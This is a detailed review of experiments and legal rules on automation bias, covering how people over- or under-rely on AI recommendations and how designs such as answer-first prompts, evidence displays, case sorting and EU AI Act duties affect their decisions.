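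The maze result probably overstates what a permanent bonus would achieve. Each participant worked at both rates, and people who have just earned 50 cents per maze may put in less effort for one cent than if they had never seen the higher rate. The researchers chose this design because people judge gains relative to a reference point.

The puzzles are the clearest evidence that a reward can improve judgement and not just increase suspicion, because people did not become less willing to accept correct answers. An employer who paid staff for each error they caught, rather than for each correct decision, would also give them a reason to reject good recommendations.

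### What training has achieved

Some training teaches people that systems fail. According to Kupfer and colleagues, Skitka's group explained automation bias to some participants in a flight simulation and encouraged them to verify the system. These participants did better than a control group and people who were only prompted to verify. In several simulations of process control, where an operator supervises an industrial plant, trainees experienced failures of the support system during practice and later relied on it less and checked it more.

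People can rely less on a system without judging it more accurately. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 116 people in which the order of a system's successes and failures shaped their view of it. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated its abilities. Explanations did not correct either impression. Training that consists mainly of failures could therefore replace some overreliance with underreliance, which is harmful if the system is usually right.

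By contrast, the three wrong suggestions at the start of Beck and colleagues' experiment had no effect on later reviews. Those participants had to spot the errors themselves, whereas a trainer can make sure everyone notices a failure. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that organisations plant errors in their systems and point out any that staff miss, which would give feedback even to people who have stopped checking.

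Other training teaches the subject itself. In a study of 210 nurses and physicians that Romeo and Conti review, staff who had trained in treating wounds accepted the AI's wrong advice less often than the others. The study did not assign the training at random, so the trained staff may have differed in other ways. In an experiment where 40 university students assessed loans, giving some of them knowledge about lending alongside the AI's predictions helped them evaluate the predictions critically and rely less on wrong ones. Subject knowledge gives people an independent way to check a recommendation, so it should make them more accurate and not just more suspicious.

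General knowledge about AI is less dependable. In the study of 9,000 people identifying aircraft, those who knew least about AI tended to avoid its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most struck the best balance. If knowledge causes the difference, a short introductory course could lead people who avoid AI advice to rely on it too much. But the study compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it can't show what a course would do. The trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy suggests that such courses don't reliably protect people.

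A person can know that a system fails, or know the subject, without knowing which evidence to look for first. A trained doctor, for example, can still open a patient's file to find support for the system's diagnosis. To test whether training reduces this verification bias, an experimenter would have to teach people to look for evidence against a recommendation and record whether they do.

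## Trials of changing when and how the recommendation is shown

When designers add an explanation or a warning, the recommendation is still on the screen from the start and can become the reviewer's first idea of the answer. Designers can instead withhold the recommendation until the reviewer has answered, allow more time for doubtful cases, or show evidence in place of the recommendation. These changes act more directly on anchoring, and some also affect what the reviewer looks for.

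### Answering before seeing the recommendation

Doctors sometimes interrupt a quick judgement with a checklist, a pause or an instruction to rule out an alternative diagnosis. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

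The researchers compared six conditions:

- Participants worked without AI.
- The AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared at once.
- They appeared at once, with the AI's level of confidence when it was unsure.
- They appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- They appeared after the participant had answered, and the participant could then change the answer.
- They appeared after a 30-second wait.

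The last three are the forcing designs. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing its suggestion immediately. But it did not significantly improve accuracy across all meals. Together, the two rows of the table imply that people did slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. They seem to have caught more errors partly by rejecting more good advice.

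The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether it helps more to commit to an answer or just to have time before seeing the advice.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their wish to use the system at 3.6 with forcing and 3.8 without it, and their trust at 3.7 and 3.9. Neither difference was significant, though participants found the forcing designs more complex. The claim rests mainly on correlations showing that people who did better when the AI was wrong liked and trusted it less, possibly because they had noticed its mistakes.

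People who enjoy effortful thinking liked the forcing designs less but gained more from them on the full task. When the AI was wrong, they found both the right ingredient to replace and its best replacement in 11% of cases with forcing and 2% without. For the other participants, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient alone.

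Later work supports the idea that answering first makes people more independent, but not that it makes them more accurate. Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, describe an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues in which 19 radiologists read X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI and found it less helpful, but took no longer. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, cite another experiment by Fogliato's group that found no significant difference in accuracy between answering first and seeing the advice first. Le and colleagues also warn that experts who answer first may make less use of advice more accurate than their own judgement.

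### A first answer to defend

If early information weighs more than late information, as Simon and Read predict, asking people to answer before they see the recommendation favours their own impression over the system's. This protects them from anchoring on the system, but it also gives them a view to defend. Buçinca and colleagues expected people in the waiting condition to form a hypothesis and then check whether the AI's explanation supported it, which is also what someone with a verification bias would do.

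Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on which answers people stick to. Suppose a person working alone answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a system answers 80 correctly, and their mistakes are independent.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right at first** | 56 | 14 |
| **Person wrong at first** | 24 | 6 |

The person and the system disagree on 38 questions. Someone who always adopts the system's answer gets 80 right, and someone who never does gets 70. Adopting it in 40% of the disagreements, regardless of who is right, gives 74. To beat the system, people have to keep their right answers much more often than their wrong ones. For example, keeping 60% of their right answers and 30% of their wrong ones in these disagreements gives 81.

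Answering before seeing the recommendation can't help with the six questions that both the person and the system get wrong, and it encourages the false confirmation that Rosbach and colleagues describe. If the person and the system tend to fail on the same questions, there could be as many as 20 that both get wrong.

People don't always defend their first answer stubbornly, as the experiment with scripted diagnoses showed.

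### More time for doubtful cases

If anchoring comes from adjusting too little, more time should help people move away from a recommendation. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues model anchoring as a distortion of Bayes' rule. For a yes-or-no question, the odds that a person gives to "yes" are

(evidence ratio)^α × (advice ratio)^β × (prior odds)^γ

The evidence ratio is the likelihood ratio for "yes" against "no" from the evidence, and the advice ratio is the same ratio from the system's output. All three exponents are 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. Anchoring on the advice corresponds to a β above 1, and confirmation bias to a γ above 1.

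Suppose a student at first seems equally likely to pass or fail a course. Records like the student's are four times as common among those who fail as among those who pass, but a system that is right 75% of the time predicts a pass. The odds of failing are then 4 to 3, or a 57% chance. Someone with a β of 2 treats the prediction as 9-to-1 evidence for a pass instead of 3-to-1, and puts the chance of failing at only 31%.

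To test the effect of time, the researchers asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass. After 15 practice cases, participants saw the AI's prediction for each of 36 students and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to judge each case. In eight cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants disagreed with these errors 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed about 10% of the time however long they had.

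This fits simplification, since errors decreased when people had more time. But the experiment had no group without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from having longer to read the student's record. Agreement with the system is also an imperfect measure of β, because someone who gives the record too little weight (α below 1) will agree with wrong advice too.

Extra time is not always useful. Accuracy with a system can be written as

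P(agree | system right) × P(system right) + P(disagree | system wrong) × P(system wrong)

If more time makes people disagree more often, it raises the second part but may lower the first. Rastogi and colleagues therefore propose giving the longest time to cases where the system is unsure and the shortest to those where it is confident. They prove that this is the best way to divide a fixed amount of time, provided that extra time helps only when the system is unsure.

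The researchers tested the rule on 479 people, who each judged 40 students. People working alone had 25 seconds per student. The groups with AI had an average of 17.5 seconds per student, with the time divided equally, at random or by the rule. Under the rule, participants had 25 seconds for each of the 20 students about whom the AI was least confident and 10 seconds for each of the others. One group following the rule also saw a label stating whether the AI's confidence was low or high.

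The rule made no significant difference to overall accuracy, which was between 61% and 62% in every group, including the one without AI. It helped only when combined with the label, and only in low-confidence cases where the AI was wrong. In those cases, people with the label were right 44% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups with AI and 62% among people working alone. The rule and label together therefore recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. No group had the label without the rule, so the improvement may have come from the label rather than the time.

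Participants in the group with the rule but no label agreed with the AI's confident predictions slightly less often than the other groups did, possibly because of the rule. The researchers suggest that these participants formed too low an opinion of the AI because they spent most of their time on doubtful cases.

The rule also depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its errors. In this experiment, the AI was right in 70% of the cases where it was confident, so participants had the least time for the six students about whom it was confidently wrong. In the low-confidence half, it was right only half of the time, no better than chance. Withholding the prediction in those cases might have been simpler. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) cites a study by Ma and colleagues that showed recommendations only when the AI was more likely to be right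 but always showed the explanation, and overreliance fell.

### Evidence in place of a verdict

A more radical option is to give no recommendation at all. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) compares two imaginary advisers. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives evidence for and against that idea and any alternative you propose. Miller argues that decision-support systems should be more like Prudence, and calls this hypothesis-driven support or "evaluative AI".

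Miller draws on research into how experts decide. They use intuition to narrow the options to a few, then look for evidence about each one. Good experts look for evidence against an option as well as for it. A recommendation disrupts this process by fixing attention on one answer, and an ordinary explanation then gives reasons for that answer. If Miller is right, his design should reduce both anchoring and verification bias, because anyone who asks about a favourite option also sees the evidence against it. He intends it for decisions that are important, fairly rare and not urgent.

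Le and colleagues, who include Miller, tested a version that measures the "weight of evidence" each feature provides for an option:

weight = log [P(feature | option) / P(feature | any other option)]

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio used earlier for confirming evidence. Suppose a house's age is four times as common among low-priced houses as among others, and its location is half as common. The weights are log 4 and log ½, which add up to log 2, so together the two features double the odds that the price is low. Adding the weights assumes the features are independent within each price class, which may not be true of, say, a house's age and construction quality.

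The experiment asked 302 people to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it. A second group, which followed a forcing design from earlier research, saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third, hypothesis-driven group saw the evidence about all three prices and no prediction. The AI was wrong about half of the houses.

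| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a person states and what turns out to be true. People who saw evidence for every price scored significantly better than people given the other two designs, and took no longer. The group that saw only the evidence for a hidden prediction did badly because many people could not tell which price the evidence supported.

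If an AI is wrong half the time, any design that reduces agreement with it looks good. At the rates in the table, showing evidence for every price instead of the prediction reduces agreement with wrong answers more than agreement with right ones only if the system is wrong more than about one time in four. With a more reliable system, people might do better with the prediction.

The evidence can also mislead. In a smaller follow-up, in which 95 people explained their choices, everyone in the hypothesis-driven group misjudged the price of one house. All the evidence favoured a medium price, but the true price was high. The system supplies this evidence, just as it supplies explanations, so reading it does not count as checking.

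Kornowicz found no benefit in a test with 375 people in Germany, who estimated the probability that a person earned more than the median income. Each participant judged four people from 20 characteristics, such as age and education, and could earn up to £6 for accuracy. Participants in the hypothesis-driven group saw the evidence for and against a high income only when they clicked to show it.

This group had the worst average Brier score, 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people without AI and 0.17 for people who saw only a recommendation. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The differences between the five groups were not significant, and the scores are noisy because each person made only four judgements. The hypothesis-driven group took 52 seconds per judgement, compared with 41 for people who had no AI or saw only a recommendation.

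Only 63% of Kornowicz's hypothesis-driven group opened the evidence in every round. This may help explain why the two results differ, since Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically. Miller values giving people control over what they see, but that control also lets them skip the evidence, so the design does little to improve the judgement of someone who wants to save effort. However, another of Kornowicz's groups saw all the evidence automatically, without a recommendation, and did not do significantly better than people without AI either.

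Both experiments asked lay people to make everyday estimates, not the important decisions that Miller had in mind. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that is closer to his proposal and displays evidence for and against different skin-cancer diagnoses. Nobody had tested the tool on users when Kornowicz wrote later that year.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Two designs can produce equally accurate decisions but different kinds of mistake. Benk and Miller looked for such a difference among 290 people who solved word puzzles by deciding whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Some worked without help, and others explored evidence from GPT-4 without a recommendation. Three other groups received recommendations that were right 70% of the time, by themselves, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations.

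Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d') differed significantly between the groups, but recommendations reduced how much evidence people needed before deciding that a theme was present. This threshold, c, was lower than that of people working alone by 0.19 with a bare recommendation, 0.21 with exploration tools and 0.34 with an explanation. The hypothesis-driven group's threshold was only 0.09 lower, which could be due to chance.

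The baseline threshold was 1.16, so participants were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. Someone with that threshold and a d' of 1.5 would find 34% of the themes that were present and wrongly report 3% of those that were absent. The 0.19 reduction in threshold would raise these figures to 41% and 4%.

Benk and Miller call this a "hidden bias", but the result shows only that recommendations shifted the threshold, not that they made it worse. Whether the shift does harm depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In their example of a forensic analyst looking for a suspect, a lower threshold means more false accusations and fewer missed culprits. If both mistakes were equally bad and half of the puzzles contained the theme, the best threshold would be 0, and the recommendations would have moved people towards it.

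The advantage of the hypothesis-driven design over a bare recommendation is also uncertain. Benk and Miller compared each group with the people working alone, and the difference between 0.19 and 0.09 is small given a standard error of 0.06. People took longer with the hypothesis-driven design, 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9.

Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. Participants who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their thresholds were no different. However, all the participants were lay people, so the result applies only to differences in knowledge among puzzle-solvers. Whether a trained forensic analyst's threshold would shift in the same way remains to be tested.

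### Questions and counter-evidence

A system can also give a recommendation and then challenge it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recommends two ways of doing this. The paper distinguishes weak automation bias, in which a person follows the system without looking at contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person follows it despite having seen that evidence. The weak form resembles simplification, and the strong form can be a verification bias if trust in the system leads the person to explain the evidence away.

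A reflection machine shows the user questions about a recommendation before they act on it. In medicine, the questions might be why the system suggested a diagnosis, which other interpretations are possible, or whether something unusual about the patient matters. The user has to engage with the questions but doesn't get a second recommendation.

A defeater is a reason to doubt the recommendation. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the data or the way the system processed it, while a rebutting defeater supports a different answer. If the system diagnoses condition A from a scan, a rebutting defeater might be laboratory results from the patient's record that are more typical of condition B. These results do not depend on the system's reading of the scan, so comparing them with the diagnosis counts as checking. A defeater opposes the user's choice only if the user is inclined to accept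 the recommendation.

Both designs could counter verification bias by directing users' attention to evidence that a person defending the recommendation would avoid. But a defeater is informative only if it appears more often for wrong recommendations than for right ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and that a defeater appears for eight of those and for 27 of the 90 right ones. Eight of the 35 recommendations with a defeater are then wrong, so a user who sees one should put the chance of a mistake at about 23%. That is high enough to justify a closer look at the recommendation, but too low to justify rejecting it on the defeater alone.

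Jovchevski and colleagues discuss several weaknesses of their proposals. Too many defeaters could overload people, who might start to ignore them, and people might answer a reflection machine's questions without thinking. The machine might also ask the wrong questions. They reply that people defer less to questions than to statements, and that unpredictable follow-up questions would be harder to answer mechanically. This is plausible, but questions can steer people too. For example, asking a doctor "Have you ruled out pneumonia?" brings pneumonia to mind as effectively as a recommendation would.

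The paper argues for the designs but does not test them. Trials of similar remedies have been disappointing. In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary study, arguments for both answers did not significantly improve accuracy. Bach and colleagues cite a controlled trial in which teaching medical students cognitive forcing strategies did not reduce their diagnostic errors.

### What ophthalmologists thought of the extra work

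Bach and colleagues asked eye doctors how such remedies would fit into their working day. At Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark, an AI system marks signs of diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, on images of the retina. The doctor on duty has to finish each assessment within an hour of receiving the images, while the patient waits at the hospital. In 2018, Denmark had 383 ophthalmologists for almost 700,000 patients, or about 1,800 each.

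The researchers first observed and interviewed doctors who used the system. The doctors found that the markings saved time but could be deceptive, because the AI marks only signs of diabetic retinopathy, not glaucoma or tumours. An unmarked image can therefore lead to an omission error even when the system has worked correctly.

The researchers then built a prototype with three measures against anchoring: "hear the story first", justify the decision, and consider the opposite. Six ophthalmologists tried it. They recognised the danger of anchoring and thought the measures could help them stay focused through the day, but they worried about the time the measures would take. They disagreed on whether their diagnoses would improve, and some believed they could not become more accurate. They thought the measures would be more useful for complicated cases.

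These are opinions about a prototype, and the researchers did not compare diagnoses made with and without it. The doctors who thought they had nothing to gain may have been right, or may have been unaware of their anchoring, like the estate agents who denied that the asking price had affected them.

Their concern about time is reasonable, because a remedy applied to every case adds work to all of them but can prevent a mistake in only a few. In Benk and Miller's experiment, working from evidence took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than working from a recommendation. At that rate, a doctor who assessed 100 patients would need about 33 more minutes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision, which is close to what the ophthalmologists wanted.

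The table compares these remedies with explanations, warnings, rewards and training. The bias listed for each remedy is an interpretation, because few of the trials tested for it directly.

| Remedy | Bias it mainly addresses | Evidence | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Simplification | Reduced overreliance in large mazes, mixed results elsewhere | Can make a wrong answer more persuasive |
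| Warnings and reminders of responsibility | Simplification | Warnings increased some kinds of checking in a hiring experiment, but neither improved choices | Extra time, and a false sense of having checked well |
| Rewards for accuracy | Simplification | Worked best where people could find the mistake by trying harder | Money |
| Training | Simplification | Practice with failures reduced reliance, and subject knowledge looks more useful than general knowledge of AI | Training time, possible underreliance |
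| Answering first, waiting, or asking for the advice | Anchoring | Buçinca and colleagues: 27% correct instead of 8% when the AI was wrong, no overall gain | Some good advice rejected, a first answer to defend |
| More time where the system is unsure | Anchoring | *Deciding Fast and Slow*: a gain only with a confidence label and only on low-confidence errors | Little time to catch confident errors |
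| Evidence for each option, without a verdict | Anchoring and verification | Le and colleagues: better judgements; Kornowicz: no gain; Benk and Miller: equal accuracy, threshold close to that of unaided people | More time in two of the three experiments, and evidence that can mislead |
| Reflection machines and defeaters | Verification | Jovchevski and colleagues: an argument, not a trial | Time, overload, answers given by routine |

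## Whole decision procedures: dividing cases, auditing and legal duties

With explanations, warnings and forcing designs, a person still reviews every recommendation. An organisation could instead let the system decide some cases alone, send the rest to a person, and audit a sample of both. Whether that is better depends on how much human review improves the decisions.

### Should a person review every case?

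Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. They report results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). This shortfall was slightly larger in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27).

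People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI alone correctly classified 73% of hotel reviews as fake or genuine, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves. The accuracy rates alone may also account for part of the difference. If people and the AI made independent mistakes on the hotel reviews, the AI was right in about 69% of the cases where they disagreed, so a person who overruled it was usually wrong.

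The shortfall could come from overreliance or underreliance, and the pooled figures don't separate the two. The standard is also demanding, because an organisation has to know in advance whether its staff or its system is better.

More recent evidence points the same way, though not consistently. Recchia and colleagues note that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of them in the first review, and found a shortfall of 0.35. They could use only 171 of their 1,955 effect sizes for this estimate, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage.

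Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This comparison was exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. Only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a clear gain.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, attribute some of the shortfall to the design of the experiments. Participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 review. When participants saw the AI's explanations without this feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). When they received both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), but that estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and is compatible with no gain. None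 of the experiments assigned feedback at random.

### Which cases to leave to the system

An average over all cases can't show which ones need a person. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a method for working this out. It needs a calibrated system, meaning that of all the statements it rates 80% likely to be true, 80% are true. Let x be this probability. If the system decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees x gives the right answer. To maximise accuracy, an organisation should automate a case when

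max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

V(x) is all the designer needs to know about the people. It already includes the effects of their knowledge, laziness and biases, so the designer doesn't have to measure these separately. The researchers estimated V(x) by showing 1,501 people GPT-4o's probabilities for 30 statements each, drawn from a database based on Wikipedia. GPT-4o had no internet access, but participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each right answer and saw the correct answer after every statement.

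| System's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy if the system decides | Estimated accuracy if a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People's judgement helped when the system was uncertain. But when the system gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it. Someone reasoning correctly would do at least as well as the system, because they could always follow it, so people were giving its confident answers too little weight.

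The shape of V(x) also determines what to show the person. Suppose half the statements in a batch have a probability of 24% and the other half have 81%. Someone who sees the exact figures will be right about 76% of the time, compared with about 63% for someone who knows only the average, 52.5%. Because V(x) curved upwards, the best policy was to show people the exact probability. If a confident system had made people much lazier, hiding some of its confidence could have been better.

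Agarwal and colleagues then tested five policies on new participants, who made 80,000 judgements. The table gives the average time per statement, counting automated statements as zero.

| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the system's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
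| People decide everything and see one of three levels of probability | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| System decides confident cases, people see the probability for the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| System decides confident cases, people don't see its probability for the rest | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Letting the system decide everything would have given 73.3%. Dividing the cases was therefore 1.6 percentage points better than full automation, and 2.6 points better than having people review every case with the probability shown. It also more than halved the work. Showing people the probability for the remaining cases made no significant difference, because the system was uncertain about those cases and its probability gave people little information.

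People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the system was certain than when it was evenly divided. This looks like simplification, but it is also sensible under the rule for a single check, since a confident system is less often wrong. It did little harm, because the information people gathered for themselves was almost as good as before. Trusting that information too much was the larger problem. When participants called a statement definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. According to the researchers' model, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting distrust of the AI. The overconfidence resembles the verification bias of holding on to one's own view, though the researchers did not ask participants for their own view before showing them the probability. In the researchers' earlier work with radiologists, distrust of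 the AI had been the main problem.

This result is compatible with the many experiments in which people followed wrong advice. Those experimenters often planted the mistakes or chose questions that the system would get wrong, and a person can accept many of a system's mistakes and still overrule it too often in the cases where its confidence is high.

The method has two main limits. It assumes V(x) stays the same when the policy changes, which was nearly true here, since the predictions for the five policies were within 1.6 points of the results. It also assumes the system's confidence remains calibrated, which an organisation has to keep testing as cases change. The thresholds of 33% and 69% are specific to amateurs checking facts with GPT-4o, and a better system would be confident about more cases.

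### Scoring the parts before the whole

People can use structured methods to judge the cases left to them. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, by Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony in MIT Sloan Management Review, proposes one called the "mediating assessments protocol". Decision-makers list the aspects that matter, assess each one separately, and only then form an overall verdict. Where possible, a different analyst assesses each aspect and compares it with similar cases. A company considering a takeover might score the target's finances, technology and managers before anyone says whether to buy it. In an interview reported by the NZ Herald, Kahneman said an essential purpose of the method was "basically to delay intuition".

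If Simon and Read are right that an emerging conclusion changes how people weigh the evidence, separate scores should help reduce verification bias, because people give each score before they have a conclusion to protect. Listing the aspects in advance should also make it harder to save effort by skipping one. Both of these are inferences. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a later account of the method, gives its main aim as reducing noise, or random variation between judgements, and a method can make judgements more consistent without making them less biased.

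The evidence for the protocol comes from research on human judgement, particularly in hiring, where structured interviews produce better results than unstructured ones. Applying it to automated recommendations is an extrapolation. Researchers have tested related steps with such recommendations, including having people decide before they see the recommendation and showing them evidence for each option, with mixed results. Separate ratings did not improve choices in Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, but the system did the scoring. If the system fills in the separate assessments, one misreading of the file can affect all of them.

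### What European law requires

European law limits how far an organisation can automate, and sets duties for those who keep a person involved. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As adopted in 2024, it also requires providers to enable those people to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which it calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act does not name the opposite tendency, to reject good advice from a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier think this may be a choice to protect human autonomy while accepting some human error.

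These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets starting dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of the first group. Systems in use before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakens a separate training duty, so that organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure it.

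A provider could argue that the Act only requires it to make awareness of bias possible, and that a paragraph in the manual does so. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. On their view, biased decisions could be evidence that a provider had failed in its duty. They admit that bias would be difficult to prove. Accepting one wrong recommendation does not prove it, re-enacting the work as an experiment is expensive, and people may not agree on the right answer to questions such as fairness. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers had been told and how quickly they had decided.

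The duty also falls on the provider, who designs the screen but controls only part of the problem, because the employer sets the workload. Article 26 requires employers and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read the duty into it too.

Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should require less bias, not just more awareness of it, and suggest that technical standards refer to the current state of research. Because warnings have had weak results, requiring less bias would favour measures other than raising awareness. One option is a duty to give reviewers the evidence they need to test a recommendation, and time to use it. An inspector could check this at the reviewer's desk more easily than establish what the reviewer was aware of. Vasconcelos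 and colleagues' maze experiments support the idea. But Fok and Weld argue that, for most tasks, no explanation makes a recommendation easy to verify, and nobody can check a forecast of reoffending on the day it is made. A strict duty would rule out systems for such tasks, including ones that predict better than people, while a loose one might produce links to documents that nobody opens. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn against prescribing the same measures for every use.

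Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions, for example where national law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards. Adding a human reviewer does not necessarily satisfy Article 22. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a lender's final decision depended decisively on the automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation whose staff are fully aware of automation bias could meet its duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22.

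### A procedure for 1,000 benefit claims

In an invented example, a benefits office receives 1,000 claims, and a system recommends whether to pay each one. The system is wrong about 100 claims. A wrong payment costs €500. A wrong refusal costs €1,500, and the claimant bears most of that. An ordinary review costs €20 and reveals 60% of mistakes.

**Sorting.** The system recommends paying 600 claims with high confidence, and is wrong about 20 of them. Reviewing one of the 600 would save (20 / 600) × 0.6 × €500 = €10 on average, which is less than a review costs, so the office pays them all without review. The office would need a legal basis under Article 22 to do this. Caseworkers review the other 400 claims, 200 of which the system recommends refusing and 200 of which it recommends paying with low confidence. It is wrong about 40 in each group, so a review saves at least 0.2 × 0.6 × €500 =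 €60.

Under **independent scoring**, the caseworker scores residence, income and household separately, then records a provisional verdict, all without seeing the recommendation. Suppose these verdicts are also right in 320 of the 400 claims.

With disclosure, the caseworker now sees the recommendation. Some claims are difficult for both the caseworker and the system, so their mistakes overlap a little more than they would by chance.

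| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Caseworker right at first** | 264 | 56 |
| **Caseworker wrong at first** | 56 | 24 |

The office can use saved verdicts to measure how often caseworkers switch and whether switching helps. A saved verdict would also be evidence in a dispute over whether a person really made the decision.

**Searching for contrary evidence.** In the 112 disagreements, the caseworker looks for evidence against each answer, which costs a further €30 per claim. If this leads to the right answer in 75% of them, 28 mistakes remain, half of them wrong refusals. Where the two answers agree, one claim in twelve is still wrong. A search is less likely to succeed there, so we assume it finds a quarter of the mistakes. Searching an agreed refusal would then save an average of 1/12 × 1/4 × €1,500 = €31, just above the €30 cost, while searching an agreed payment would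 save only €10. The office therefore searches the 144 agreed refusals and corrects three of the twelve wrong ones.

The table compares this with two simpler procedures. In the second row, staff review all 1,000 claims with the recommendation in view, catch 30% of the mistakes, and never overrule a correct recommendation.

| | Wrong refusals | Wrong payments | Cost of mistakes | Cost of staff time | Total |
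|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System decides everything | 40 | 60 | €90,000 | €0 | €90,000 |
| Staff review everything | 28 | 42 | €63,000 | €20,000 | €83,000 |
| Divided procedure | 23 | 46 | €57,500 | €15,680 | €73,180 |

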